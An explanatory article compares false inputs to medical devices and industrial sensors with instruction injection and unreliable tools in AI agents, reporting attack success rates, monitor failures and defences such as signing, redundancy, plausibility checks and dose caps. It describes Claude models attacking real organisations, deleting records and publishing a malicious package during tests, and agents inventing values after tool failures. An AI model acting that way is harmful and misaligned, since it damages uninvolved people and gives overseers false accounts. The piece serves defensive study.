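Makers often rely on the user as the last check, and most of the agents in the demonstrations asked permission before acting. But their requests did not give users enough information to know when to refuse. Claude in Chrome named the website it wanted to click on, but not the button. Before installing the stranger's software, Claude Code described the package as the maintainer's suggestion. It had already accepted the false author name, so its explanation passed the error on to the user who was supposed to catch it.

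A developer could have caught the harmful code change by opening it outside the agent, but someone who does that every time gains little from an automated reviewer. Patients with MiniMed pumps had an easier check, because they could remember whether they had started a blood glucose reading.

Automated warnings had a similar defect. The model that compared actions with the user's request referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. A reviewer who checked the reasons given for the other 13 would have found nothing wrong and might well have approved the actions.

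### How vendors responded

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. Choi reported in *Agent Data Injection*, a short note on the shopping case, that the attack still worked on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

Vendors did more to fix another set of flaws in their coding agents, which researchers presented at a security conference in August 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Anthropic released several patches, Google changed which inputs its agent trusts when it runs unattended, and OpenAI tightened its own workflows. Those flaws combined instruction injection with permissions or settings that a vendor could change. Vendors have no equivalent setting for a model's tendency to misread who wrote something, which probably explains part of why they responded differently.

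Tests on later models have focused on the software around them. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared defences for browser agents using five frontier models and 56 attacks. They assumed that an attacker could dictate a model's output once the model had read untrusted text. Their figures therefore measure how well a defence contains a misled agent, not how easily an attacker can mislead the model.

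Under that assumption, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against one earlier defence and 4.6% to 6.8% against another. Their own defence, which tracks where text came from, stopped every attack while the agent completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks. The tasks differ from those of Choi and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that strict tracking need not take away most of an agent's usefulness. However, the defence relies on trusted websites to label which parts of their pages outsiders wrote.

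### How often instruction injection succeeds in 2026

Published success rates for instruction injection vary widely. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, such as repairing software and setting up servers, with instructions hidden in the files and program output that the agents read. On average, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the outcome and in 15.4% when fixed rules did. Rates for individual models, as judged by the language model, ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but small and old models raised the average.

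No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs. An agent that withstands an attack therefore usually continues its task, and its user may never learn of the attempt. Adding warnings to the agent's standing instructions reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a subset of cases chosen because attacks on them often worked. Separate filter models only reduced the rate to near 44%.

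Developers report lower attack success rates for their newest models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI's October results, in which GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside content. If the second score means that 2.87% of attempts succeed, an attacker with 25 independent tries has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. *FrontierBreach*, a test by PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

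Where the text is hidden also matters. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that, with GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, text hidden in channels meant for instructions generally steered the agent more strongly than text in material it came across while working. A test that plants text only in ordinary data files could therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

Some tests are also faulty. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited one representative benchmark and found a defect that removed 91% of the attack texts before the agent saw them. The benchmark still counted the removed texts as attacks. If such a test reported a 5% success rate, the rate among attacks that reached the agent would be about 56%. Low rates need at least as much checking as high ones, because the totals count an attack that never reached the agent the same way as one it resisted.

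### When an honest tool is wrong

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when a tool returns a plausible wrong answer. They gave 14 models a web search, a second model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code, then altered what these tools returned. An accidental error would look the same to the agent as these deliberate ones.

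| Tool | Agent repeated the wrong result | Agent repeated it although the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

People give agents a search tool because models lack recent facts, so an agent is often right to trust the search over its own memory about who holds an office. The last column is better evidence of excessive trust. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, for example, but several named a different animal after reading altered search results. Accepting a wrong search result about arithmetic is even less excusable, because the correct answer never changes.

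Stronger models have the same problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer from a search tool about half the time, and 33.3% to 40.0% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without a tool. Errors also compound when a task needs two tools. When agents had to find a fact and then calculate with it, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 19.8% and 26.2% if both tools were wrong.

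Some agents noticed the conflict and questioned the result in their written reasoning, which sometimes included the right answer. They still gave the user the wrong answer, rarely with a warning. Telling agents to verify results reduced the problem with all three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the tools were right. Labeling a source as unreliable helped somewhat with web searches.

Checking works only if it brings in new evidence. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents wrong results in 118 data-analysis tasks, and the agents' success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. Trying again helped when the tool was wrong only once, but when it was wrong every time, some agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer. Querying a tool with a constant error again is like taking a second reading from a biased glucose sensor, because the two results can agree simply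 by sharing the same error.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failed tool honestly if their input declares the failure, but mostly invent values when they have to infer it. Tandem's pump software made a comparable error when it filled a gap in the glucose signal with a wrong trend. Tool makers can remove much of this risk by having their tools return an explicit error instead of an empty or outdated result.

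### Signs and images

Robots and vehicles use cameras to see their surroundings, so anyone who can put up a sign can supply an input. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a real stop sign, and an image-recognition program classified it as a speed limit sign. The program made this mistake in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. This was a research program, and a complete driving system could also use a map or detect the junction.

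The stickers were false data because they changed what the program took the sign to be. Machines that use language models can also read the words on a sign, so an attacker can use those words to inject instructions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that printed text in the camera's view could redirect models controlling simulated drones and cars, and a small real robotic vehicle.

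Removing all text from the image would be a poor fix, because a car has to obey genuine signs, just as a coding agent has to follow genuine maintainers. But the car cannot tell from the words alone whether the highway authority put them there.

### A false premise from a trusted source

An agent's own operator can also give it wrong information. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In these tests, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the testers had left the connection open through a configuration mistake. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its public products.

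Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth when it discovered transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

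The false statement was authentic, unaltered and on time. It may have done more damage than one wrong search result, because it changed how the models interpreted everything afterwards. A model that assumed the internet was simulated could mistake a real company's website for a convincing part of the exercise. In one incident, the internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it later recognised the mistake.

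Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, from July, relied on this explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment revised that view and faulted the models for biased reasoning, which discounted evidence that the systems were real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

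In Anthropic's tests, fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results from the incident, without what came before, were much more likely to identify them as signs of a real system. The difference could reflect biased reasoning in the original run, or a false premise that the fresh copies had not received. A second experiment is harder to explain by a false premise. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

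Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. Correcting the premise helped the other model only in the extreme case, so better instructions alone would not have been enough.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, is investigating the incidents, which matters because Anthropic was otherwise judging its own products.

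Anthropic also found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A separate monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. The alarm in the infusion pump experiments failed similarly, because it relied on the same falsified signal as the controller.

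## How can a system tell a true input from a false one?

An insulin pump that receives a glucose reading of 80 cannot look up the true value, but it can check who sent the reading, compare it with a second measurement, or work out whether glucose could have fallen to 80 since the last reading. An AI agent has similar options when a tool returns a result. A false input may pass any one of these checks, so designers need to know which errors each check misses.

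### What authentication proves

In a common form of authentication, a glucose sensor and a pump hold the same secret key. The sensor uses the key to compute a short code from each reading and sends both to the pump. The pump repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the two codes differ. Someone without the key can only guess the code, and the designer can make a correct guess as unlikely as necessary by using a longer code.

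An eavesdropper could still record a genuine reading with its code and send both again later. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) recommend numbering signed messages so that the receiver can refuse one it has already seen. Authentication also has to work in both directions. *Can Formal Security Verification Really Be Optional?* points out that an impostor can pose as either the implant or the machine that reads it, and a doctor who receives data from a false implant may choose the wrong treatment.

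These methods protect a number only after the sensor has produced it. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020), cryptography has largely solved secure communication between digital devices, but "there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself". A sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal and the signal into a number, and the device computes the authentication code from that number, so a wrong signal produces a wrong number with a valid code.

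A sensor's signal can be wrong because the sensor is faulty, as the recalled Libre 3 sensors were, or because someone has interfered with it. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) simulated a car braking on ice while one wheel-speed sensor gave a false signal, and the car skidded off the road. Digital protection applied after the measurement could not have corrected that signal.

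A sensor that works perfectly can mislead too. If someone holds a flame to a thermometer, the thermometer correctly measures the hot air around it, but a heating system that treats that reading as the room's temperature will switch off.

Many industrial sensors have too little computing power for cryptography. Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, describe a way to identify such a sensor by the random noise in its readings, which differs slightly between units because of small manufacturing variations. In two water-system test plants, their software recognised sensors with 90% to 97% accuracy. The method needs no extra hardware, but it has to collect a series of readings before it can identify a sensor. It also checks only the source of the readings, so a genuine sensor that always reads 10 centimetres too high would probably keep the same noise pattern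 and pass.

### Emergency access to an implant

Authentication is awkward for implants because an emergency team that has never met the patient must be able to get access within minutes. Rostami, Burleson and colleagues (2013) point out in *Balancing Security and Utility in Medical Devices?* that if implants required a password or key, every legitimate programmer in the world would need a valid one, and no attacker could be allowed to obtain one. They also note that a worldwide certificate system, like the one used for websites, would have to protect the secret key in every programmer, and that the website system has had failures. The implant could check credentials online, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Security and Privacy for Electronic Health Data* notes that this requires an internet connection, which may not be available.

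Researchers have therefore looked for something that anyone at the bedside can prove and a distant attacker can't. Most proposals rely on being close to the patient or touching them:

| Proposal | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Key sent as sound | The implant makes up a key and emits it as sound, which takes 0.4 seconds | The sound source must sit about 1 cm under the skin, too shallow for a defibrillator |
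| Key sent as a weak current | The implant sends the key through the patient's body | One estimate of the speed is as low as 0.469 bits an hour |
| Ultrasound timing | The implant uses the travel time of sound to limit how far away the programmer can be | It needs radio shielding and usually more power than radio |
| Worn shield | A device on the body checks who is calling and jams unauthorised commands | Jamming can disrupt other equipment and break radio laws |

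At 0.469 bits an hour, sending an ordinary 128-bit key would take more than 11 days. Ultrasound is more practical. Sound travels about 34 centimetres through air in a millisecond, and an attacker cannot speed it up, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. *A Survey on Privacy of Health Data Lifecycle* (2023) describes a test of one protocol based on proximity, using a transmitter implanted in beef. The shield is the only proposal in the table that protects existing implants without changing them.

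The most fully developed touch-based proposal uses the heartbeat. In *Heart-to-Heart (H2H)*, a system built by Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar (2013), the programmer and the implant measure the intervals between heartbeats at the same time. These intervals vary unpredictably by small amounts, and each beat yields about four random bits. If the two measurements nearly match, the implant grants access, which ends when the programmer loses contact with the patient. The measurements can't match exactly because the devices read the heart from different places and both readings are noisy. The mismatch makes the cryptography harder to design, and the 2013 review found weaknesses in two earlier heartbeat schemes.

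Touching a patient does not prove that someone is a doctor, but the designers accept this because "physical access to a patient means the ability to harm or cure." They also deliberately let the implant open to any programmer when an acute heart attack flattens the heart signal and leaves nothing to match. They judge this gap acceptable because such events are rare and locking out rescuers would be more dangerous.

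The scheme depends on the assumption that nobody can measure the heartbeat intervals from a distance. Cameras can estimate a person's pulse from subtle changes in skin colour. In 2013 the designers tested the best-known system of this kind and found that it revealed nothing useful about the random bits, but that was only one system, and cameras have improved since. *An Evaluation of ECG use in Cryptography for Implantable Medical Devices*, by Rushanan, Foo Kune and colleagues, notes that all such protocols rely on the same assumption.

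A later proposal, *Finger-to-Heart (F2H)*, has the doctor scan the patient's fingertip instead. This works when the heart signal doesn't, but a fingerprint never changes, so an attacker could use a stolen copy for years unless the scheme includes another safeguard.

The 2013 review concluded that no proposal struck a fully satisfactory balance. Requiring touch still seems best for emergencies, because it gives a paramedic access while keeping out an attacker across a train carriage. Routine visits can use stricter checks, because the patient's own clinic has time to retrieve a key.

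### Outvoting a false reading

Even a genuine sensor can be wrong, so a system also needs a way to check its readings. Redundancy means measuring the same thing in more than one way, so the system can notice or outvote an error.

Suppose a patient whose true glucose is about 120 wears three sensors, which read 118, 121 and 40. The mean is 93 and the median, the middle value, is 118. Under the invented insulin rule from earlier, a reading of 120 would give a dose of 1.10 units an hour. Using the median would give 1.08, and using the mean would give 0.83. If the bad sensor read 400 instead of 40, the mean would rise to 213 and the dose to 2.03, but the median would only rise to 121. The median stays between the two good readings however wrong the third sensor is.

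With only two sensors, reading 118 and 40, the system could tell that one is wrong but not which, like the redesigned 737 MAX.

In general, a system needs 2f + 1 readings to outvote f false ones, so it takes three to outvote one and five to outvote two. The median of 2f + 1 readings has f readings on each side. If the median is false, at most f − 1 of the others are false, so each side contains at least one true reading. The median therefore always lies within the range of the true readings.

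Many systems have sensors that measure different but related things, such as the flow into a tank and the level of the water. Ordinary voting can't compare these readings, but a mathematical model of the system can combine them to work out its state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that a similar limit applies to systems that follow linear equations. If such a system has p sensors and the false ones can report anything, the number of false sensors it can correct is always less than p/2.

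Their proof depends on whether two different states could explain the same data. For example, four sensors might be used to tell whether a water level is 0.5 or 0.8 metres. If two sensors fit the lower level and two fit the higher, either pair could be false, and no calculation can tell which. In general, the system can correct q false sensors only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

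Almost all linear systems can correct for the largest possible number of false sensors, which is one out of three or four and two out of five or six, but the exceptions matter in practice. For example, a pump may receive data from a glucose sensor, a heart-rate monitor and a step counter. If only the glucose sensor responds to glucose, the other two cannot correct it.

A better controller does not get around the limit. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that a controller can keep such a system stable despite false sensors only if the system's state can be recovered despite them.

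### Agreement among parties that may lie

The 2f + 1 rule assumes that one trustworthy computer receives and counts all the readings. Safety-critical systems often use several computers in case one fails, and these need to act on the same value. A faulty sensor may send different values to different computers, and a faulty computer may misreport what it received.

Lamport and colleagues described this problem as a story about generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be his.

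Three generals cannot reliably agree on an order if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending them different orders.

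A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard and then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have the commander's true order and one honest report of it, which outvote the lie. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. This takes nine messages to settle one value. In general, coping with f traitors takes 3f + 1 generals:

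| Task when up to f participants may be false | Number needed | One false | Two false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Outvote the false readings, with one trusted computer counting | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agree on a value among computers that may lie to one another | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

Signatures remove the last requirement. If nobody can forge the commander's signed order, Lieutenant 2 cannot misreport it, and any lieutenant who sees two contradictory orders signed by the commander knows that the commander is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues found a solution using signed messages that works for any number of generals and traitors.

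The computers can still agree on a false value. If the commander stands for a glucose sensor that wrongly reads 40, they will all agree on 40. The system needs several sensors to guard against a bad reading, and a method of agreement so that every computer uses the same value for each sensor.

### When several readings are wrong together

Voting works only if most of the readings are true. If the three glucose sensors read 40, 42 and 121 while the true value is 120, the median is 42 and the system ignores the only good sensor. The dose falls to 0.32 units an hour. Here the mean, 68, is closer to the true value but still far too low.

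Two sensors may fail like this by coincidence, but a common-cause failure, in which both fail for the same reason, is more likely. The sensors may come from the same defective lot or use the same faulty software, or the same person may have tampered with both.

Voting among sensors loses much of its benefit if even a modest share of failures have a common cause. If each of three sensors has a 1% chance of being badly wrong and the failures are independent, a majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. If one failure in ten comes from a cause that affects every sensor, that rate rises to about 0.12%, four times as high. Adding two more sensors would cut the rate to 0.001% if failures were independent, but it would stay above 0.1% with the common cause, because extra sensors of the same kind would be affected too.

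Sensors of different kinds help more than sensors of the same kind, which can share an error. Ahmed and Zhou describe two ways to measure the water level in a tank from above. An ultrasonic sensor times an echo of sound, while a radar sensor times an echo of microwaves. Sound travels at about 331 metres a second at 0 °C and about 350 at 30 °C. Two ultrasonic sensors set up for 0 °C and uncorrected for temperature would both measure a distance of 1 metre as about 95 centimetres at 30 °C. They would agree, but both would show the water about 5 centimetres too high. Adding a radar sensor would reveal the error, because temperature barely affects the speed of microwaves. A patient with a glucose sensor can check it in a similar way with a finger-prick blood test.

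Using different kinds of sensors also makes attacks harder, but Ahmed and Zhou note that comparing sensors and actuators fails if an attacker controls all of them.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A plausibility check compares an input with what would be expected from physics, history or other inputs. It can help even when there is only one sensor.

In a water tank, the change in level equals the volume that flows in minus the volume that flows out, divided by the area of the base. If a tank with a base of 2 square metres takes in 2 litres a second and releases nothing, the level should rise by 6 centimetres a minute. If the sensor shows a rise of only 2 centimetres after a minute, the reading is 4 centimetres below the prediction. The system raises an alarm when the gap between reading and prediction exceeds a threshold.

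Choosing the threshold means trading false alarms against missed errors. In this invented case, the sensor takes one reading a minute, and its ordinary random noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Chance that a single reading exposes a 3 cm error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 66 a day | 84% |
| 3 cm | 4 a day | 50% |
| 4 cm | 1 every 11 days | 16% |

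A persistent fault will usually trigger the alarm eventually, even with the widest threshold, because the sensor keeps taking readings. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the false value just inside it. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) argue in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that the usual measure of an alarm, the share of attacks it catches, is useless against such an attacker. That share is zero by definition, because the attacker adapts to whatever threshold the designer picks.

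They propose to measure the harm an attacker can do without setting off the alarm. One axis of their graph shows the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, such as how fast it can raise the water level. The other shows the expected time between false alarms. If two detectors give false alarms equally often, the better one is the one that limits an undetected attack to a smaller deviation. They prefer the time between false alarms to a percentage because a percentage doesn't show how often the system checks for an attack. A threshold of 3 centimetres in the table gives a false alarm on only 0.27% of readings, but that amounts to four a day.

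Alarms that remember past gaps do better on this measure. A simple alarm with a threshold of 3 centimetres never goes off if the gap is 1.5 centimetres every minute. An alarm with memory can add up the gaps, subtracting 1 centimetre each time to allow for noise. The total then grows by half a centimetre a minute and passes a limit of 5 centimetres in the eleventh minute.

Urbina and colleagues compared a simple alarm with one that has memory, using a tank in a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. The tank's normal maximum level was 0.8 metres and it overflowed at 1.1, so a hidden error of 0.3 metres was enough to spill water. With the simple alarm, undetected attacks could cause a large spill unless the threshold was so tight that false alarms became very frequent. The alarm with memory prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

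One false alarm every 170 minutes may be tolerable in a water plant with an operator on duty. On a ward with 20 patients and one device each, that rate per device would mean about 170 false alarms a day, and nurses would soon start to ignore them.

A better prediction also leaves less room for hidden errors. In another part of the plant that controls the water's acidity, an attacker could drive the pH (lower means more acidic) below 5 without detection, whichever model the alarm used. This took more than five minutes with the most detailed model and less than three with two others. The check therefore gave a person time to step in but didn't stop the attack.

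Glucose is much harder to predict than water in a tank, because it depends on meals, exercise and illness that the pump may have no data on. The threshold for flagging a reading therefore has to be wider, which makes a false reading easier to miss. A strict check can also cause harm, because a true reading during an emergency may be as surprising as a false one. A pump that discarded implausible readings could discard the first sign of a dangerous fall in glucose.

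### Probing the surroundings

Active sensors, such as radar and ultrasonic sensors, send out energy and measure what comes back. The drip sensors in infusion pumps do the same with light. Shoukry and colleagues proposed that an active sensor should vary its signal at random moments that an attacker cannot predict. A real echo will change at once, but a signal supplied by an attacker will change late because the attacker's equipment takes time to respond. They tested the idea on the kind of magnetic sensor that measures wheel speed.

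Within months, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed in a reply, *Sampling Race*, that an attacker could bypass the check completely. They supported this with analysis and an experiment in which they built the check into a real medical drop counter and then defeated it. In their view, no defence available at the time was both robust and general enough to protect active sensors from false signals.

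The idea may still be useful as one safeguard among several, because it forces an attacker to react quickly. But its protection depended on attackers' equipment being too slow, which a designer cannot control. Ahmed and Zhou also object that probing interferes with the sensor's normal work, and they prefer passive checks for critical plants.

### Checking what an agent reads

A tool can sign its outputs much as a device maker signs firmware. The software around the agent checks the signature before the model sees the text. This would detect whether someone had altered a stock figure on its way from the hospital's database to the purchasing agent. The output should also carry a timestamp or sequence number, or a genuine figure from last month could pass as today's.

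The authenticity check has to happen outside the model. If the model judged authenticity from the text alone, a stranger could write that the signature was valid, and the agent might believe it, just as the agent in the false-data study accepted forged author names.

A shop's signature on a page of customer reviews proves that the page came from the shop, but strangers wrote the reviews. For the signature to be useful, the signed data has to record who supplied each part, and the agent's software has to keep those records separate from the text. A signature also would not reveal the extra zero in the stock database.

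Signatures are also useful when several agents work together. If one agent tells another that the supplier has confirmed an order, the second has to trust the report. If it receives the supplier's signed confirmation, it can check this for itself. But language models usually summarise what they pass on, and changing a single word invalidates a signature, so the agents would have to forward the original along with the summary.

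Plausibility checks suit the stock error better. If the ward had 25 vials yesterday, uses five a day and has received no delivery, the database should show 20. Ordinary software can calculate that a figure of 200 is 180 too high, without using a language model. Such a check can't verify whether a supplier has really changed its bank account.

For a claim like that, the agent needs a second, independent source. It can check a suspect invoice by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, rather than the one printed on the invoice, because whoever forged the account number could have supplied that phone number too. Similarly, ten websites that copied one mistaken article count as one source, and the delivery records cannot correct the stock database if they take their figures from it.

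### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Developers often use a second language model to check the first. This works best if the models make different mistakes, but they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

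| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, shared an underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them on different designs. In one pair from two companies with no publicly stated connection, the models gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. So buying the second model from a different company helps less than one might hope, especially if both models are accurate.

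Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, where they pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. When they agree, they are wrong about 2% of the time. But if they tend to fail on the same hard questions, both might be wrong on 12% and pick the same wrong answer on 60% of those. They would then be wrong about 9% of the time when they agree. That is still better than the 20% error rate of one model alone, but much worse than if their errors were independent.

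Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges have the same problem. When one model graded others without an answer key, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It inflated scores especially for models from its own company. It also underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had gotten wrong. A developer that grades a new model with an older one could therefore miss some of the improvement.

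Using many models does not solve the problem either. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm use a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the 20 firms used language models, around 20% got none. Some of that agreement is reasonable, since every firm may be right to reject a weak applicant, but the models clearly did not provide 20 independent opinions.

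The study tested models available by mid-2025 on exam questions and job applications, not on work with tools. It measured mistakes that come from the models themselves. Agents can also make the same mistake because of a shared input, since two models that read the same false web page can both repeat it even if their own errors are unrelated.

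## How can designers limit what a false input makes a system do?

Every check described so far misses some kind of false input, so a careful designer assumes a false input will get through and works out how much harm it could do. The designer can cap what the actuator delivers, let a simpler program overrule the main one, or restrict which inputs can influence which actions. All three work even if nobody notices the false input.

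### Limits on the dose

Designers can limit an insulin pump's delivery rate, how quickly that rate rises, and the total it delivers over several hours. We can use the invented insulin rule to see what each limit achieves. As before, the patient needs 1.2 units an hour to hold glucose steady, and glucose normally sits at 130 mg/dL. We assume that each extra unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL immediately, although real insulin takes hours to act.

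Suppose the sensor sticks at 400. The rule sets the rate at 1.0 + 0.01 × 290 = 3.9 units an hour, which is 2.7 more than the patient needs. Two extra units are enough to lower glucose from 130 to 70, below which it is dangerous, so the patient is in danger after 44 minutes. If the pump has a maximum rate of 2.0 units an hour, it delivers only 0.8 more than needed, and the same fall takes 2.5 hours. With that maximum, a reading of 4,000 would do no more harm than one of 400, because the pump would deliver 2.0 units an hour in either case.

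The pump can't tell a stuck sensor from a real emergency, so the limits also slow treatment when glucose really is high. In this table, each row adds a limit to those above it:

| Limit added | Sensor stuck at 400: time until glucose falls to 70 | Glucose truly at 300: time until it falls to 180 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| Maximum rate of 2.0 units an hour | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
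| Rate may rise by at most 0.4 units an hour, each hour | 3.5 hours | 6.3 hours |
| At most 1.5 extra units in any six hours | 7.6 hours | 14.5 hours |

The limit on total insulin protects the patient most but also has the greatest drawbacks. It holds glucose at 85 until the six-hour window allows more insulin, so someone has about as long as a night's sleep to notice the fault. None of the limits makes a permanently stuck sensor safe. They determine how long a person has to respond, so a pump with a reliable alarm and a carer nearby can have looser limits.

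A maximum rate also doesn't protect against a reading that is too low. If the sensor sticks at 40, the rule sets the rate to 0.3 units an hour, which is 0.9 too low, and glucose climbs by 27 an hour. A minimum rate would slow the climb, but it would also keep the pump from suspending insulin when glucose really is low. Low glucose usually does serious harm sooner than high glucose, so it makes sense to leave the minimum at zero and rely on an alarm.

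The same limits suit an AI agent that spends money. The payment software can enforce a maximum amount per payment, a maximum number of payments per hour and a maximum total per week. The total matters because an attacker who can redirect one $500 payment can probably redirect twenty. These limits have to be enforced outside the model, since the model may not follow an instruction never to spend more than $500. Maximums also don't prevent an agent from doing too little. A small standing delivery every week would help in the case of the hospital agent that read 200 vials instead of 20 and ordered nothing.

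### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

A fixed cap doesn't adjust to circumstances. Two units of insulin an hour may be safe for a patient whose glucose is 300 and deadly for one whose glucose is 75. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a more flexible arrangement, called Simplex, for systems whose main controller is too complex to verify.

Simplex has a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always bring the system back to safety. At every step, the switch predicts where the complex controller's next command would lead. It lets the command through if the result is inside the region and otherwise hands control to the simple controller.

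Safety then depends only on the simple controller and the switch, however many errors the complex controller contains. This assumes that the engineers described the physical system accurately and that the switch receives accurate data about its condition. If the switch uses the same false sensor reading as the complex controller, it will allow the same wrong dose, just as the infusion pump's alarm stayed silent in the drip-sensor experiments.

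In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) built a safety layer for artificial pancreas systems, which combine a glucose sensor, a dosing program and an insulin pump. The layer runs in the pump, after the dosing program, and predicts the patient's condition over the next 30 minutes and the next two hours. If it expects glucose to leave the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, it plans how to bring glucose back into range and replaces the program's doses accordingly.

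The researchers tested the layer on 20 virtual patients in 17,640 simulated runs of 12.5 hours each. They corrupted the dosing program's internal values to imitate faults and attacks, which produced a hazard in 6,545 runs. They then repeated those runs with several safety layers:

| Safety layer | Hazards it corrected |
|---|---|
| Predicts one step ahead with equations for the body's response | 21.1% |
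| Fixed safety rules | 50.9% |
| Learned model without the rules | 52.7% |
| KnowSafe, a learned model trained to respect the rules | 92.8% |

The rules specified when to raise or lower insulin but not by how much. The learned model produced exact doses, but some of them broke the rules. Another learned model corrected 85.4% of the hazards, but it also intervened in 96.9% of the harmless runs and created new hazards in 21.3% of them. KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of the harmless runs and created no new hazards.

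The 92.8% figure applies only when the layer receives true sensor readings. When the researchers falsified the readings too, and added a detector that rebuilt the patient's condition from earlier trustworthy data, the success rate was 88.7%. The virtual patients also never ate or exercised during a run, and the tests used the same kinds of fault as the training data. KnowSafe's learned models are also much harder to verify than the simple controller used in Simplex. For a real patient, it would still be worth keeping the fixed rules or a plain dose cap underneath KnowSafe.

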